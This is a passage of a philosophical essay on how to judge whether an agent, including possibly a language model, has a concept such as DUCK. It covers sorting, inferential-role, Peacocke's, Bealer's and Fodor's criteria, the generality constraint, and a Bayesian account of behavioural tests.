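# How to tell whether an agent has a concept when behaviour and self-report do not settle it

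## What it means to have a concept, and what has to be judged

A concept is a constituent of thoughts. Rey, in *Concepts* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), compares it to a word, which is a constituent of the sentence that expresses the thought. Someone who thinks that ducks float uses a concept of ducks and a concept of floating. Someone without a concept of ducks cannot think that ducks float, though they may have other thoughts about the same birds. Philosophers often write concepts in capitals, so DUCK is the concept and "duck" is the English word. People readily credit an adult English speaker with DUCK, but they disagree about whether infants, animals and computer programs have concepts, and about what would show that they do.

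Suppose two agents apply the word "duck" to the same birds. Both use it for mallards and eiders, withhold it from geese, and hesitate over the same distant silhouettes. They also say the same things about their own thoughts, so when one reports thinking about a duck, the other does too. It is not obvious that both must have the concept DUCK, even though nothing either agent does gives an observer a reason to credit one and not the other. A concept is something an agent thinks with, and sorting birds and reporting thoughts, however well, may not guarantee that the agent thinks with DUCK.

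The philosopher Jerry Fodor argues in *Having Concepts* (2004) that, roughly, an agent has the concept DOG if it can think about dogs "as such", and lacks the concept if it cannot. Suppose that dogs are Granny's favourite animals. Someone who can think about Granny's favourite animals has not thereby shown that they have DOG. They would have to think about those animals as dogs. Theories of concept possession disagree about what more is required, if anything. Some add an ability to sort dogs from other things, and others a readiness to draw certain inferences about them.

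### Concepts, contents and vehicles

Researchers also disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes the default position in cognitive science, on which a concept is a mental representation, an item inside the thinker that stands for something. Other philosophers hold that a concept is an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about cats. Still others think it is an abstract object, the meaning that a word expresses and that many people can grasp. If DUCK is a representation, the question about the two agents is whether each has an internal item of the right type. If it is an ability, the question is what each can do, and if it is an abstract meaning, whether each stands in the right relation to it. On all these views, an agent possesses a concept when the concept is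 available for its thoughts, and a possession condition is whatever a thinker must satisfy to have a given concept.

Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, defines the content of a representation as what it represents, and a vehicle as the part of a cognitive system that carries a content or might carry one. The concept DUCK has ducks as its content, while the belief that a duck is on the pond has a whole state of affairs as its content. In a brain, the vehicle might be the activity of one neuron or of a large population of them. Having a separate word for the vehicle lets a researcher refer to it before knowing what it represents, or whether it represents anything, just as someone who can't read English can still measure the ink marks that make up "duck". The same content can also have different vehicles, such as the written word "duck" and the spoken one.

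Psychologists sometimes use "concept" for all the information a person uses to recognise ducks and reason about them. In the encyclopedia entry *Concepts*, Shea (2024) reserves the word for the representation and calls the information a conception. A person who hunts birds and a person who keeps them as pets bring different information to mind, but in Shea's sense they can still be using the same concept. Shared concepts make disagreement possible. If two people dispute whether ducks feel the cold, and the dispute is more than verbal, they must share the concept DUCK while believing different things about ducks.

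A concept's reference is the thing it picks out, and a mode of presentation is the way a thinker thinks of that thing. Babylonian astronomers had one concept for the morning star and another for the evening star, and did not realise that both referred to Venus. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke turned cases like this into a test, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, by which two concepts are distinct if swapping one for the other can turn a trivial thought into an informative one. For example, the trivial thought that George Orwell is George Orwell can become informative when it is changed to the thought that George Orwell is Eric Blair.

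Two agents who apply "duck" to the same birds may still think of the birds in different ways. Their concepts may not even refer to the same things, because people misapply their concepts. Shea gives the philosopher Tyler Burge's example of someone who thinks that arthritis occurs in muscles. That person is mistaken because their concept still refers to a disease of the joints.

### Having a concept, using it, mastering it and naming it

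Having a concept is a standing condition that persists between the occasions when an agent uses it. A sleeping ornithologist, for example, has DUCK but is not using it. Fodor similarly distinguishes thinking about a dog, which is an episode that happens at a particular time, from having DOG, which requires only being able to think such thoughts. So an observer who looks inside an agent once, when it is not thinking about ducks, and finds nothing to do with ducks has learned little about whether it has the concept.

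Mastery is harder to separate from possession, and not everyone agrees that they are separate. Greenberg (2007) reports in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought* that Burge's arguments have convinced most philosophers that a thinker can have thoughts involving a concept without fully grasping it. In one of Greenberg's examples, Newton had thoughts, often correct, about the limits of particular series when he developed the calculus, but his best attempts to explain what a limit is were confused. Judges who had never encountered economic theory seem to have reasoned with EXPECTED UTILITY when they weighed the cost of a precaution against the harm it might prevent. Greenberg admits that these cases only show how people ordinarily describe one another, and that a critic could treat such descriptions as just a convenient way of talking.

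In *Fully Understanding Concept Possession*, Verdejo (2018) examines the stricter view and argues that if possession conditions fully settle which concept is which, nobody genuinely possesses a concept that they do not fully understand. Newton would then have had some neighbouring concept. Which view a judge takes affects how they interpret mistakes. If one of the two agents thinks that ducks are mammals, a strict judge may conclude that it lacks DUCK, and a lenient one that it has DUCK but understands it poorly.

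The lenient reading gains some support from the fact that mastery has several parts. Ball, in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, compares it to mastery of the piano. Some pianists improvise brilliantly but cannot read music, and others have the technique but play mechanically. Mastery of a concept likewise combines knowledge, powers of recognition, habits of reasoning and links to the outside world, and a thinker can lack any of these without lacking the rest. Someone who wrongly believes that 1 is a prime number has not mastered PRIME NUMBER, but could still prove that there are infinitely many primes. In another of Ball's examples, the philosopher Hilary Putnam knew that elms are a type of tree but knew nothing else about them. A low score on a quiz about ducks is therefore evidence that a thinker lacks some part of mastery, but it does not show that they lack the concept.

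Knowing a word for something is also different from having the concept. "City" and "metropolis" are two words for one concept, and Shea's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science allows that people can have concepts for which they have no word. A person can also write a word without having its concept, as when a clerk copies "duck" from one crate label to another without knowing what it stands for. This is one reason why the two agents' shared vocabulary does not settle the matter.

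### Whether the agents can differ, and how anyone could find out

The metaphysical question of whether agents who are alike in some respect can have different concepts is easily confused with the evidential question of how anyone could find out which concepts an agent has. The philosopher Colin Allen separates the two in *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999). He offers behavioural grounds for crediting animals with concepts, but denies that these grounds are an account of what having a concept is. He compares them to blood on a man's socks, which can be a good reason to think him a murderer even though socks have nothing to do with what murder is.

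We can answer the metaphysical question without answering the evidential one. Suppose a philosopher proved that agents with the same behaviour always have the same concepts. A judge would then know that two agents with the same behaviour either both have DUCK or both lack it, but would still not know which.

The metaphysical question also has no definite meaning until someone says what the agents share. Philosophers often put it in terms of supervenience. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* roughly defines states of one type as supervening on states of another if there can be no difference among the first without a corresponding difference among the second. The question is then whether concept possession supervenes on behaviour, or only on something more inclusive. "Identical" may mean any of the following.

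| What the agents share | What that means for the two agents | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Actual behaviour | So far they have said and done the same things, self-reports included | How they would respond to birds and questions they have not met |
| All behavioural dispositions | They would respond alike to any bird and any question | The internal steps that lead to the response |
| Internal functional organisation | Their internal states have the same causal relations to inputs, to each other and to outputs | The material, for instance neurons in one and silicon in the other |
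| Physical make-up | They are exact physical copies | Where they live and how they came to be as they are |
| Surroundings and history | They live among the same birds and speakers and have the same past | Anything inside them, unless they also share it |

Physical copies also share their functional organisation and their dispositions. Sameness in the other rows does not guarantee the same surroundings and history, so these have to be added separately. They are included because externalist accounts hold that the world outside a thinker helps determine what its concepts refer to, so even exact copies in different places might think about different things.

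Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) distinguishes between passing a test, having a disposition to pass it, and having the capacity to pass it. A pass is not conclusive evidence of a disposition, because it may have been an accident. A capacity shows in behaviour only when the agent's other internal states allow it. A birdwatcher with a reason to lie about ducks has the capacity to name them correctly but, for the moment, no disposition to do so. Failures, like successes, can therefore have more than one explanation.

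The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that we could make sense of asking whether a dog knows that its master is home or that Mr Smith, who is its master, is home. His doubt is about modes of presentation, the different ways of thinking about the same thing, and it would also apply to the concept DUCK. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that Davidson is in effect asking for proof, and that a person's words do not guarantee a correct interpretation either.

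Most philosophers who credit animals with concepts argue that concepts best explain a body of data. Birds that hide food, for example, retrieve the more perishable items first. Those that have stolen food hide their own again if another bird watched them hide it. The simplest account is that the birds represent kinds of food, places and onlookers. This could be wrong, as any scientific explanation could, and it would be odd to apply a stricter standard to the claim that an agent has the concept DUCK.

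### When a test counts as evidence

Evidence short of proof still needs a rule. A test supports the claim that an agent has a concept only if passing is likelier for an agent that has the concept than for one that lacks it. How strong the support is depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' theorem:

odds after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate with the concept ÷ pass rate without it)

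Suppose a judge thinks an agent is as likely as not to have the concept DUCK before it takes a test. In this invented example, 90% of agents with DUCK pass the test, and so do 60% of agents without it. Among 100 agents of each kind, 150 would pass and 90 of those would have DUCK, so a pass raises the probability that the agent has the concept from 50% to 60%. A pass is weak evidence, even though nearly every agent with DUCK passes, because agents with the concept are only 1.5 times as likely to pass as agents without it. A failure is stronger evidence. Only 10 of the 50 agents that fail would have DUCK, so a failure lowers the probability to 20%.

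Most of the work in designing a test goes into lowering the pass rate of agents without the concept. If all the pictures show mallard drakes, an agent can pass by looking for green heads. Adding brown females and green-headed birds that are not ducks makes that strategy fail. If the pass rate without the concept then falls to 10% and the rate with it stays at 90%, a pass moves even odds to 9 to 1 that the agent has the concept. Repeating a test is less useful than it looks. If the ratio of the two pass rates is 1.5, two passes would move even odds to 2.25 to 1, but only if the second result does not follow from the first, and an agent that looks for green heads will look for them every time.

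The rule also implies that behaviour could not distinguish the two agents if the one without DUCK had exactly the same dispositions as the one with it. Both would have the same chance of passing any behavioural test, so the ratio would be 1 however many tests they passed. Behavioural tests could still provide evidence against imperfect imitators, such as the agent that looks for green heads. To decide whether an agent is a perfect imitator, a judge would need another kind of evidence, or a reason to think such imitators improbable from the start.

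### Language models in outline

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple numerical operations, that developers train on large amounts of text. It splits its input into words or parts of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, each of which computes new lists from those of the layer before. The lists a layer computes for a given input are its activations. The model uses the final activations to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model produces all its output this way, including sentences about its own thoughts. Training sets the weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input. *What the Hell Is a Representation,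 Anyway*, an essay on interpreting such networks, proposes treating aspects of the network as vehicles and asking separately about their contents, which in a network that classifies images might include dog heads or curves. If a language model has the concept DUCK, its activations are the natural place to look for the vehicle of a particular thought about ducks, while its standing ability to have such thoughts would depend on the weights.

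## Choosing a criterion: abilities, inferences or thought itself

To decide whether two agents who behave alike both have the concept DUCK, we need a criterion, a statement of what having the concept requires. Philosophers have based criteria on what thinkers can do, on the inferences they draw, on the intuitions they would have, and simply on whether they can think about ducks. Some of these criteria make possession a matter of behaviour, while under others an agent could pass every behavioural test and still lack the concept.

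### Sorting and recognising

The simplest criterion credits an agent with the concept DUCK if it can tell ducks from other things. Fodor says psychologists often take this criterion for granted, and he quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that current accounts of word meaning all assume something like it. To meet it, an agent would have to respond one way to mallards, eiders and ducklings, and another way to geese, grebes and wooden decoys. The response could be pressing a key rather than saying a word.

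A sorting criterion is most plausible for observational concepts, which apply to things because of how they look, sound or feel. RED is the usual example, and if having RED requires sorting things by colour, a colour-blind person may be unable to have it. AND, by contrast, has no instances to sort. DUCK lies in between. Most people recognise ducks by sight, but a blind person who has only read about ducks also seems able to think about them. A strict sorting criterion would imply that this person cannot.

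Nobody can sort every duck, either. Fodor points out that some dogs are too far away for any signal from them to reach us, that others died long ago and left no trace, and that some might resemble cats so closely that no human could ever tell the difference. If having the concept DOG required sorting all of these, no human would have it. A reasonable sorting criterion can therefore require only that an agent recognise good examples in favourable conditions, such as a mallard in daylight at twenty metres.

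### Inferential and functional role

Other criteria concern the inferences an agent is prepared to draw. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* uses the example of VIXEN. To have VIXEN is to be prepared to move from "x is a female fox" to "x is a vixen", and from "x is a vixen" to "x is a mammal". DUCK has no such simple definition, but a comparable condition might require an agent to move from "x is a duck" to "x is a bird" and "x is an animal". An agent that sorted ducks perfectly but inferred nothing from the result would fail this condition.

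Functional role is broader than inference, because it also includes a state's causal relations to perception and action. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, adds that the role covers the effects a thought would have had in other circumstances as well as its actual effects. An agent that has never wondered whether ducks are animals can still meet the condition, provided it would conclude that they are if the question came up.

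Proponents disagree about how far a concept's role extends. Some treat it as wholly internal, so that the role of DUCK begins with a pattern of light on the retina, runs through the agent's other thoughts and ends with movements of its body. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, in a passage in *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, argues that a role must also include relations to things in the world, including past and future things. On this view, the role of DUCK begins with ducks and ends with actions that affect ducks.

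Suppose an agent has spent its whole existence connected to a perfect simulation of a duck pond. Its internal states could have the same relations to stimulation and movement as a birdwatcher's. If a concept's role includes nothing outside the agent, the agent has whatever concept the birdwatcher has. If the role also includes relations to things in the world, the agent may lack that concept, since it has never had any contact with ducks. Including those relations is one way to arrive at externalism. Mixed theories combine an internal role with a separate connection to the world.

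### Peacocke's possession conditions

A role criterion needs to say which of a thinker's many inferences count. Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) tries to do this concept by concept. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, explains that the project rests on a principle that there is nothing more to a concept than what a correct account of grasping it would mention. Each account has the same form:

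Concept F is the unique concept C to possess which a thinker must meet condition A(C).

A condition for having a concept must not use that concept to describe the thinker's own thoughts. For example, "To have DUCK is to be able to believe that something is a duck" would explain nothing, because only someone with DUCK can believe that.

Peacocke's best-known example is AND. It is the concept C such that, to have it, a thinker must find the following moves primitively compelling, and must do so because they have these forms:

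- from p and q, accepted separately, to "p C q"
- from "p C q" to p
- from "p C q" to q

Someone who accepts that ducks float and that herons wade will move to "ducks float and herons wade", and from that back to either half. A move is primitively compelling when the thinker finds it compelling, does not find it so because they inferred it from something else, and can have the concept without treating the move's correctness as depending on anything further. Ludwig notes that this explains "primitively" but not "compelling".

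The three moves determine what AND contributes to the truth of a thought. Peacocke's rule is that C stands for whatever function makes the moves preserve truth. If p and q are both true, the first move guarantees that "p C q" is true. If p is false, "p C q" must be false, or the second move would lead from a truth to a falsehood. If q is false, "p C q" must be false for the same reason, given the third move. So "p C q" is true when p and q are both true and false otherwise, which is the truth table for "and". C cannot stand for the function of OR, because "p or q" can be true when p is false, so the second move would not preserve truth.

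Concepts of things in the world need conditions that mention perception. Part of the condition for RED, for example, specifies when a thinker is disposed to believe that something they can see is C. *Concepts: Taking Psychological Explanation Seriously* (Rives 2005) gives a simple version for DESK, which requires a thinker to be willing to judge "that's a desk" in optimal conditions. Similarly, a thinker with DUCK would be willing to judge "that's C" when a duck is close by in good light, and might also have to find the inference from "that's C" to "that's an animal" compelling.

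It is hard to turn a sketch like this into a condition that only DUCK could meet. A good enough decoy would produce the same judgement, but DUCK does not apply to decoys. Peacocke's general rule is that a concept refers to whatever makes the judgements in its possession condition correct. Ludwig suggests that these judgements should only have to be rational, since an experience can justify a belief without guaranteeing that it is true. He also doubts whether many concepts have a true account of Peacocke's form that does not presuppose the concept it describes. AND is one of the easiest cases, because its truth table gives its whole meaning.

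### Bealer's reliable intuitions

Bealer (1998), in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, looks for a general account of having a concept, which conditions written for one concept at a time do not provide. He first distinguishes a weak way of having a concept from a strong one. A thinker has a concept nominally if they have beliefs, desires or other attitudes whose contents include it. The person in Burge's example, who thinks that arthritis occurs in muscles, has ARTHRITIS in this sense. A thinker has a concept determinately if they have it and understand it correctly and completely. Bealer's criterion is for determinate possession, so an agent that fails it may still have DUCK nominally.

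The criterion relies on intuitions. Bealer uses "intuition" to mean only that a claim seems true to someone considering it, whether or not they believe it. A mathematician may believe a theorem after reading the proof, though the theorem itself seems neither true nor false to her. A claim can also still seem true to someone who has stopped believing it, just as one line in the Müller-Lyer illusion still looks longer to someone who has measured both and knows they are equal.

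Suppose a person understands POLYGON completely, except perhaps for whether triangles and rectangles are polygons, and considers that question attentively, with normal intelligence and memory. Bealer says that they have POLYGON determinately if and only if their intuitions would match the truth, so that it would seem to them that a triangle can be a polygon exactly when it can be one. To apply this test to DUCK, a judge might ask whether a duckling is a duck, whether a wooden decoy could be one, and whether a duck would stop being a duck if it lost its feathers.

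What a person would intuit also depends on how clever they are and which questions occur to them, so Bealer replaces "would" with "could". It must be possible for the thinker, or for someone in exactly the same epistemic situation, to reach an answer that remains the same however much their intelligence and their stock of concepts increase. In simplified form:

Determinate understanding is defined by what it guarantees about claims that one property is identical to another. Necessarily, if a thinker understands such a claim determinately, the claim is true if and only if the thinker could settle by stable intuition that it is true.

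The phrase "if and only if" requires both that the thinker could reach every truth of this kind and that every answer their intuitions could stably settle on is true.

Thinkers can't be expected to reach every such truth, since no amount of reflection would tell anyone that water is H2O or what genetic make-up ducks share. Bealer therefore weakens the requirement to cover only the general category of a thing, such as water's being a stuff. But people who know too little can meet this weaker requirement. Hilary Putnam, for example, could not tell elms from beeches but might have had good intuitions about the general category of both. So Bealer adds that a determinate possessor can keep acquiring true beliefs without changing how they understand the concept. Someone with serious gaps in their understanding fails this condition, because enough new true beliefs would eventually fill the gaps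 and so change that understanding.

This account is hard to apply as a test. Bealer imagines a tribe whose members, by the laws of nature, fall into a fatal coma whenever anything might enable them to consider the relevant questions. On his view, they can still understand the thoughts at issue because it is metaphysically possible for beings in the same epistemic situation to answer correctly. A judge cannot observe intuitions that no actual creature could have. Even when an agent can answer, the result depends on whether it understands the questions. If it says that a decoy could be a duck, it may have misunderstood DECOY or COULD rather than DUCK.

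### Fodor's Cartesian view

Fodor groups sorting and inference criteria under "concept pragmatism", the view that having a concept consists in knowing something or knowing how to do something. On his own view, which he calls Cartesian, having the concept DUCK is just being able to think about ducks as such. A thinker who can do this can often also recognise ducks and reason about them, but neither ability is part of having the concept. An agent that wondered whether ducks sleep would have DUCK even if it were very bad at telling ducks from grebes.

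The view fits well with conceptual atomism, which holds that most concepts expressed by single words have no parts. One consequence, according to *Atomism, Pluralism, and Conceptual Content*, is that someone could have COW without having HERBIVORE or connecting the two. By the same reasoning, an agent could have DUCK without BIRD. Atomists then have to explain what makes the agent's thoughts be about ducks, if not its knowledge of them. Rives describes Fodor's answer in other work, which is that concepts get their content from law-like connections with things in the world.

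Fodor gives three arguments against the rivals of the Cartesian view. He describes them as persuasive rather than conclusive, and he does not claim to have proved the view itself. Jesse Prinz and Andy Clark replied by defending a connection between concepts and action, while Peacocke and Rives defended possession conditions and constitutive inferences.

### Which inferences belong to the concept?

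The argument from analyticity begins with the question of which inferences an agent must be willing to draw to have the concept DUCK. Holists say that every inference involving ducks is required, while molecularists say that only some are.

If holism is true, hardly anyone shares a concept. Two people have different concepts of a duck if one believes that ducks mate for life and the other does not, so they only seem to disagree about ducks. Someone who learned something about ducks this morning also cannot remember what they believed about ducks yesterday, because they no longer have the concept they believed it with. Fodor takes these results to refute holism. He also rejects the suggestion that people need only similar concepts, not identical ones.

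A molecularist has to separate inferences that belong to the concept DUCK from those that merely reflect beliefs about ducks. For example, "if it's a duck, it's an animal" looks like part of the concept, while "if it's a duck, it likes bread" looks like a belief. Philosophers call truths that hold in virtue of meaning analytic and all others synthetic. W. V. Quine doubted that there was a principled line between them, and asked how anyone could tell which sentences are analytic. Fodor objects instead that nobody can say what would make an inference analytic. He thinks Quine's complaint is the wrong one, since a distinction might exist even if nobody could apply it. Fodor sees no reason to believe that BACHELOR has UNMARRIED as a part. Convention is also a doubtful explanation, since nobody ever stipulated what the concept BACHELOR applies to, and "copper is a metal" seems to owe its truth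 partly to copper. If there is no such distinction, molecularism fails too, and there is no other way to choose which inferences an inference criterion should use.

Peacocke replied that his theory needs only a priori truths, which a thinker can know without relying on experience for evidence, and not truths that hold purely in virtue of meaning. Someone with the concept AND can know a priori that "p and q" entails p, but it does not follow that meaning alone makes the entailment hold.

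Rives attacks a different part of Fodor's case, the evidence that concepts lack parts. For example, thinking BACHELOR seems no harder than thinking UNMARRIED, which would be surprising if BACHELOR contained UNMARRIED along with other concepts. Rives answers that an inference can belong to a concept without reflecting its parts. A mind could store "from DUCK, infer BIRD" as a rule, called a meaning postulate, while DUCK itself remained simple. Fodor himself endorsed such rules in 1975. They are appealing for concepts like RED, because if COLOURED were one part of RED, another part would have to supply the rest, and there is no concept of redness without colour.

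Fodor later objected that meaning postulates break the link between a concept's structure and what it takes to have the concept. Rives compares a concept to a dollar bill. Being made by the Federal Bureau of Engraving and Printing may be essential to the bill without being one of its parts, and a rule may likewise be essential to DUCK without being part of it. If the rule is essential, anyone who has the concept must be willing to follow it.

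Rives admits that this does not answer Quine. Fodor imagines two minds that both infer "mammal" from "whale", one by a meaning postulate and the other from general knowledge, and asks how else they would differ. If they would not, calling one inference a "meaning postulate" adds nothing. The same question arises for two agents who both infer that a duck is a bird. Rives proposes treating people's judgements as data, as linguists do with judgements about which sentences are acceptable. English speakers can tell that "bachelors are unmarried" is true just by understanding it, which they cannot do with "bachelors are frustrated". Fodor concedes that such intuitions are respectable evidence for a conceptual connection, unless something else explains them. This method works better for BACHELOR than for DUCK, since "ducks are animals" could be part of the concept or just a belief that nobody has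 had reason to question.

### Do abilities combine as concepts do?

People can think indefinitely many thoughts, and anyone who can think one thought can also think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The usual explanation is that thought is compositional, which means that thinkers build complex thoughts out of simpler concepts, and the content of a thought depends on those concepts and how they are arranged. Someone who has the concepts BLUEBIRD and NIGHT-FLYING can therefore think about night-flying bluebirds without learning anything more. Fodor's second argument is that abilities do not combine in this way.

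A sensible sorting criterion requires only that a person recognise good examples in favourable conditions. The best time to recognise a blue thing is in daylight, and the best time to recognise a night-flier is at night. Fodor imagines a species, the Night-Flying Bluebird, that is best recognised by a song practically nothing else sings after dark. A person could be good at recognising both blue birds and night-fliers without ever having heard the song, so being able to sort two kinds of thing does not guarantee being able to sort the things that belong to both. If recognition were part of having each concept, a person might have the two simpler concepts and lack the complex one, contrary to compositionality. Pet fish are a real example, because a good example of a pet fish is not a good example of a pet or of a fish.

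Fodor thinks inference criteria face the same problem. A person can have the concept of a form of argument without finding every valid argument of that form compelling, because they may fail to recognise the form when one premise is half a million words long. An inference criterion must therefore be limited to cases where the form is easy to see, but cases that are easy for the parts of a complex concept may not be easy for the whole concept.

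Peacocke replied that concepts combine at the level of reference. On this view, BLUEBIRD contributes to a complex concept the things it is true of, not the thinker's way of recognising them. Someone who knows what it is to be a bluebird and what it is to fly at night knows what a night-flying bluebird would be, even if they would never spot one. The reply works so long as recognition requirements apply only to simple concepts, though it makes sorting a less general test. A judge could still ask an agent to recognise ducks, but could not conclude from its failure to recognise a night-flying duck that it lacked the concept of one.

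### Sorting by the right concept

The argument from circularity applies most directly to agents who behave alike. Suppose an agent lacks the concept DOG but has BARKER, the concept of a thing that barks. If all dogs bark and nothing else does, the agent can still sort dogs from everything else.

A defender of sorting can appeal to possible cases as well as actual ones. How an agent sorted a duck that could not quack, or a parrot that had learned to, would show which concept it was using. Fodor answers that some different concepts apply to exactly the same things in every possible case, such as TRIANGLE and CLOSED TRILATERAL. A triangle has three angles and a closed trilateral has three sides, but no figure, real or imagined, would separate an agent that counts angles from one that counts sides. Still, Fodor assumes that someone could have TRIANGLE without CLOSED TRILATERAL, just as someone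 could have TWO without THE ONLY EVEN PRIME. Bealer draws a similar contrast in logic, where it is a logical truth that triangles are triangles but not that triangles are trilaterals.

According to Fodor, the only fact that would show that an agent was sorting by TRIANGLE is that it was sorting by TRIANGLE, or by some concept that is the same as a matter of conceptual necessity. But an agent can sort by a concept only if it already has that concept. On the sorting criterion, an agent has DUCK if it can sort things by DUCK, so the criterion takes for granted what it was meant to explain.

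This shows that sorting alone is not enough to have a concept, but the two geometers might still behave differently in other ways. The one who has never thought about sides might be surprised to learn that all triangles have three of them, and might make a mistake in a proof. Inferences could therefore distinguish agents that sorting cannot. Fodor argues separately against inference criteria.

Fodor uses AND as the example in that argument because it is the most favourable case for his opponents. He agrees that we can state what "and" means by giving rules of inference. Such a statement may use the concept AND, just as an English dictionary uses English. But an account of what it takes to have AND may not use the concept, because it would then assume the ability it was supposed to explain.

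A thinker might accept "p and q" whenever they accept p and accept q, but only by reflex or because of a rare disease. To exclude such cases, Peacocke requires that the thinker find these inferences compelling because of their form. Fodor considers two meanings of "form". The logical form of "John swims and Mary swims" includes AND, so a thinker who responds to it must already have AND. The syntactic form is just an arrangement of symbols, which does not make an inference valid. Fodor thinks that finding the inference compelling, in the relevant sense, means finding it valid, and that this requires knowing what "and" means.

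Fodor's case against syntactic form is the weaker of the two. A defender of Peacocke could say that the syntax causes the thinker to make the inferences, without the thinker first recognising them as valid, and that the whole pattern of inferences determines what the symbol means. Fodor could answer that syntax might also trigger a reflex. The defender would then need to explain how reasoning differs from a reflex, perhaps by its effects on the thinker's other beliefs and plans. That explanation would require a larger functional role than the three inferences for AND.

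The dispute remains unsettled. Verdejo defends inferential role semantics against Fodor, distinguishing the circularity that Fodor alleges from the kind that arises whenever researchers find that two things are equivalent. Horsey (2006) adopts Fodor's atomism but argues that it also needs some rules of inference. Adding rules is most natural for logical concepts, because a law could connect DUCK with ducks, but the world contains no ands for a law to connect with AND. Fodor's own criterion for having AND requires only that a person can think conjunctive thoughts.

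### Whether having a concept is an ability to think

McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, objects that Fodor's view is itself a form of pragmatism, because it still treats having a concept as an ability. McGinn argues that a person may have the concept DUCK but be unable to think about ducks, just as a paralysed person has legs but cannot walk. The cause might be a splitting headache, or damage to the part of the brain used for thinking but not to the part that stores concepts.

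McGinn also argues that being able to think about ducks is not enough for having the concept DUCK. Someone who lacks the concept might be able to pay for a procedure that would install it at the press of a button. In a sense, that person is already able to think about ducks. Fodor could require that the ability come from having the concept, but then the definition would be circular. The word "think" raises a similar problem, because an animal might have ducks in mind without using concepts. If that counts as thinking about ducks, the criterion is too broad. If only conceptual thinking counts, the definition is again circular. McGinn offers only a sketch of an alternative, in which a concept is a mental representation that underlies the ability to think.

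Several of these cases depend on how we understand "able". A pianist whose hands are tied has not lost the ability to play, and a thinker with a headache has not lost the ability to think about ducks. Someone who could buy the procedure has only the ability to acquire an ability. Permanent brain damage is a better case for McGinn. If a person still stores DUCK but can never think with it again, he would say that they have the concept, but they do not have it on the usual understanding, which requires that a concept be available for thought. On McGinn's view, it would be reasonable for a judge to search for a stored representation in an agent that shows no sign of being able to use it.

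### The generality constraint

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a further requirement in 1982, which is compatible with several of these criteria. He called it the generality constraint:

If a thinker can think that a is F and that b is G, they can also think that a is G.

Anyone who can think that the duck is asleep and that the heron is hungry must be able to think that the duck is hungry. Evans's reason was that thoughts share parts. The thought that John is happy shares what it attributes with the thought that Harry is happy, and shares whom it is about with the thought that John is sad. If an agent responded to a sleeping duck with a single internal state that played no part in its responses to waking ducks or sleeping herons, it would be responding to the scene as a whole. We would then have little reason to say that it was thinking of the duck as a duck.

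Fodor's claim about John and Mary is similar, but he treats it as a psychological law, whereas Evans's constraint is a condition on having such thoughts at all. According to Ludwig, Peacocke argues that the constraint follows from his general account of possession conditions. Peacocke also derives a Productivity Principle, on which a thinker who has a concept and acquires a new way of thinking about an individual can combine the two. Someone with DUCK who is introduced to a bird called Jemima can immediately think that Jemima is a duck.

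Philosophers disagree about how general the constraint should be. Evans limited it to suitable combinations of concepts, so someone who can think about ducks and about prime numbers need not be able to think that a duck is a prime number. Others argue that even "Caesar is a prime number" expresses a thought, because people can draw inferences from it and so interpret it as a metaphor. *The Generality of Particular Thought* argues for a weaker version than Evans's. An agent that cannot make sense of "the duck is prime" fails only if the constraint is unrestricted, but one that can think that the duck is sleeping and that the heron is hungry, yet cannot think that the duck is hungry, fails even Evans's limited version.

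A judge can test for this by presenting familiar elements in new combinations. This would expose an agent that had memorised whole scenes or sentences, but not one with QUACKER in place of DUCK, because it could combine QUACKER with other concepts just as freely.

### What behaviour would settle

Suppose a judge knew all of an agent's behavioural dispositions, including how it would respond to any bird and any question. The choice of criterion determines whether this knowledge would be enough to tell if the agent has the concept DUCK.

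| Criterion | What it requires for DUCK | Would the dispositions settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Telling good examples of ducks from other things in favourable conditions | Yes, if responding differently is enough |
| Overt inference | Assenting to steps such as "it's a duck, so it's an animal" | Yes, if assent is enough |
| Internal functional role | States with the right causal relations to stimulation, movement and each other | No, because different internal steps can produce the same responses |
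| Role that reaches into the world | The right relations to ducks as well | No, because surroundings and history also matter |
| Peacocke's possession conditions | Finding certain moves and judgements compelling, for the right reason | No, because the reason may not show in the response |
| Bealer's determinate possession | Possible intuitions that follow the truth about ducks | No, because the agent may be unable to have them |
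| Fodor's Cartesian view | Being able to think about ducks as such | No, because thinking is not defined by what it leads an agent to do |

Only the criteria in the first two rows make possession fully testable from behaviour, and only in principle, since no judge can present every bird and ask every question. They also require us to describe the agent's behaviour without assuming that it has the concept. For example, "the agent presses the left key when it sees a duck" describes behaviour, while "the agent judges that it is a duck" already credits the agent with DUCK. Fodor notes that behaviourists disagree about whether such neutral descriptions are possible.

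The generality constraint is only a necessary condition, so it can count against an agent's having a concept but cannot establish that the agent has it. Even when behaviour does not settle whether an agent meets a criterion, it can still be evidence. An agent that answers questions about decoys and ducklings well is more likely to meet Bealer's criterion than one that answers them badly, and an agent's explanation of why it accepted an inference is some evidence about whether it meets Peacocke's.

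The criteria that can be fully tested are also the least plausible accounts of what it is to have a concept. An agent can sort triangles correctly using a different concept, such as that of a trilateral, and it can assent to the right inferences by reflex, without understanding them. If having a concept depends on what an agent thinks with, behaviour alone may not show whether the agent has it.

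## Prinz's duck argument and the link between concepts and action

On Fodor's criterion, an agent can have the concept DUCK whatever it does or doesn't do about ducks. In their 2004 reply, *Putting Concepts to Work*, Prinz and Clark object that this makes thinking prior to doing. It allows for what they call a pure reflector, which thinks but never acts, and for agents whose actions are unconnected to their concepts. They argue that naturally evolved creatures are not like that, because the point of having a brain is to guide a body through a complicated world.

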